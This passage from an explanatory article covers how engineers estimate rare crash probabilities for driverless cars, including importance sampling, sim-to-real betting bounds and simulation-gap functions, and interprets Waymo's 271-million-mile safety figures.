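Importance sampling can give a precise-looking but wrong answer if the engineers overlook a cause of failure. Suppose the car also crashes when its brakes fail, which happens in 1 of 4,000 runs, and they raise only the camera's miss rate. A set of 2,800 runs has a 50% chance of containing no brake failure. If it contains none, the estimate is about 1 in 8,000, while the true crash probability is three times as high. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) notes that how well a learned sampling scheme works is limited by how well it covers the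 possible failures. It proposes keeping the original probabilities and using a classifier to reduce the random error, which leaves the estimate correct on average even if the classifier is poor. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimate with a guarantee for finite samples.

These guarantees apply to the simulator's failure probability. At dusk, when the car's true crash probability is 1 in 37, both methods would still return 1 in 8,000 with a small margin of error. More simulated runs would shrink that margin without correcting the estimate. Neither method works on the road, because engineers can't restart a real car from the middle of a near miss and don't know the true miss rate that the weights require.

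### Checking the simulator against real runs

To relate simulated and real failure rates, one can assume a limit on the gap between them, or run matched pairs of trials, one simulated and one real, and measure how much they differ. When failures are rare, the second approach needs many pairs. If 2,000 pairs all agree, the zero-failure bound on the disagreement rate is still 0.15%, twelve times the simulated crash probability.

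Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid having to bound the gap. For each candidate failure chance μ, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against μ before every real run. The outcome y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run, and it multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(y − μ),

where λ is the stake. If μ is the true failure chance, the bets are fair, and the money ever reaches 20 units with probability at most 1/20. The engineers discard every μ whose gambler gets that far. Simulators only help to choose the stakes, so the remaining range is valid at 95% confidence even if they are badly wrong. In tests, it was about 52% narrower on average than the ranges from other methods.

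This doesn't reduce the number of clean runs needed when failures are rare. The stake can't go below −1/(1 − μ), or the gambler could end up in debt, so a safe run multiplies the money by at most 1/(1 − μ). After n safe runs, the gambler can reach 20 units only if (1 − μ)^n ≤ 0.05, which is the zero-failure bound again. Even a perfect simulator can't improve on 3/n here.

Comparing motion instead of failures makes better use of real runs, because safe runs also show how the car moves. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) compute a limit on the difference between the next state given by simple equations and the average next state in a detailed simulator. The limit varies with the state and action, and the controller allows for it. An earlier version of the method ignored the simulator's randomness, and its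 controller drove a small wheeled robot into obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new proof requires limits on the randomness and on how quickly the motion changes between similar states. It also covers only the detailed simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality.

### 271 million miles and the next five seconds

Driverless taxis now provide real data on a scale that few test programmes could match. In September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced an analysis of 271.3 million miles without a human driver, covering five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reported that its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the full distance. It also reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

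The comparison adjusts for where in each city the cars drive and for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow, so the result does not carry over to freeways or snowy roads. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that over about 50 million miles, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the cars crashed 4% more often than people, though the sample was small. Waymo, which counts injury crashes and uses a different human benchmark, found its largest reduction, 90%, in San Francisco.

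These rates are marginal, meaning they average over every street, hour and traffic situation the cars encounter. At 25 miles per hour, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is one crash in about 43 million five-second stretches. A monitor that always output the corresponding probability of safety would be calibrated for the fleet, but it would give the same output on an empty street as when a cyclist swerves in front of the car.

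Suppose one five-second stretch of driving in a million is dangerous and has a 1% chance of ending in an injury crash. The fleet's 271 million miles would contain about 7,800 such stretches, which would account for 78 of its roughly 180 injury crashes. The risk in each is 430,000 times the average, yet the fleet-wide rate would be the same if the risk were spread evenly over all stretches. A passenger therefore can't tell from the rate whether the next five seconds are dangerous.

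A fleet's operator could learn more from the same miles by recording a predictor's output throughout. If the predictor put those 7,800 stretches in a separate bin, and 78 crashes occurred in them, their average risk would be between about 0.8% and 1.2% with 95% confidence. This guarantee for the bin would be useful and would not require a dynamics model, provided that the stretches were independent and the same software drove all the miles. A new version of the software would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its injury-crash rate is below the human rate, and about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show the same for serious-injury crashes.
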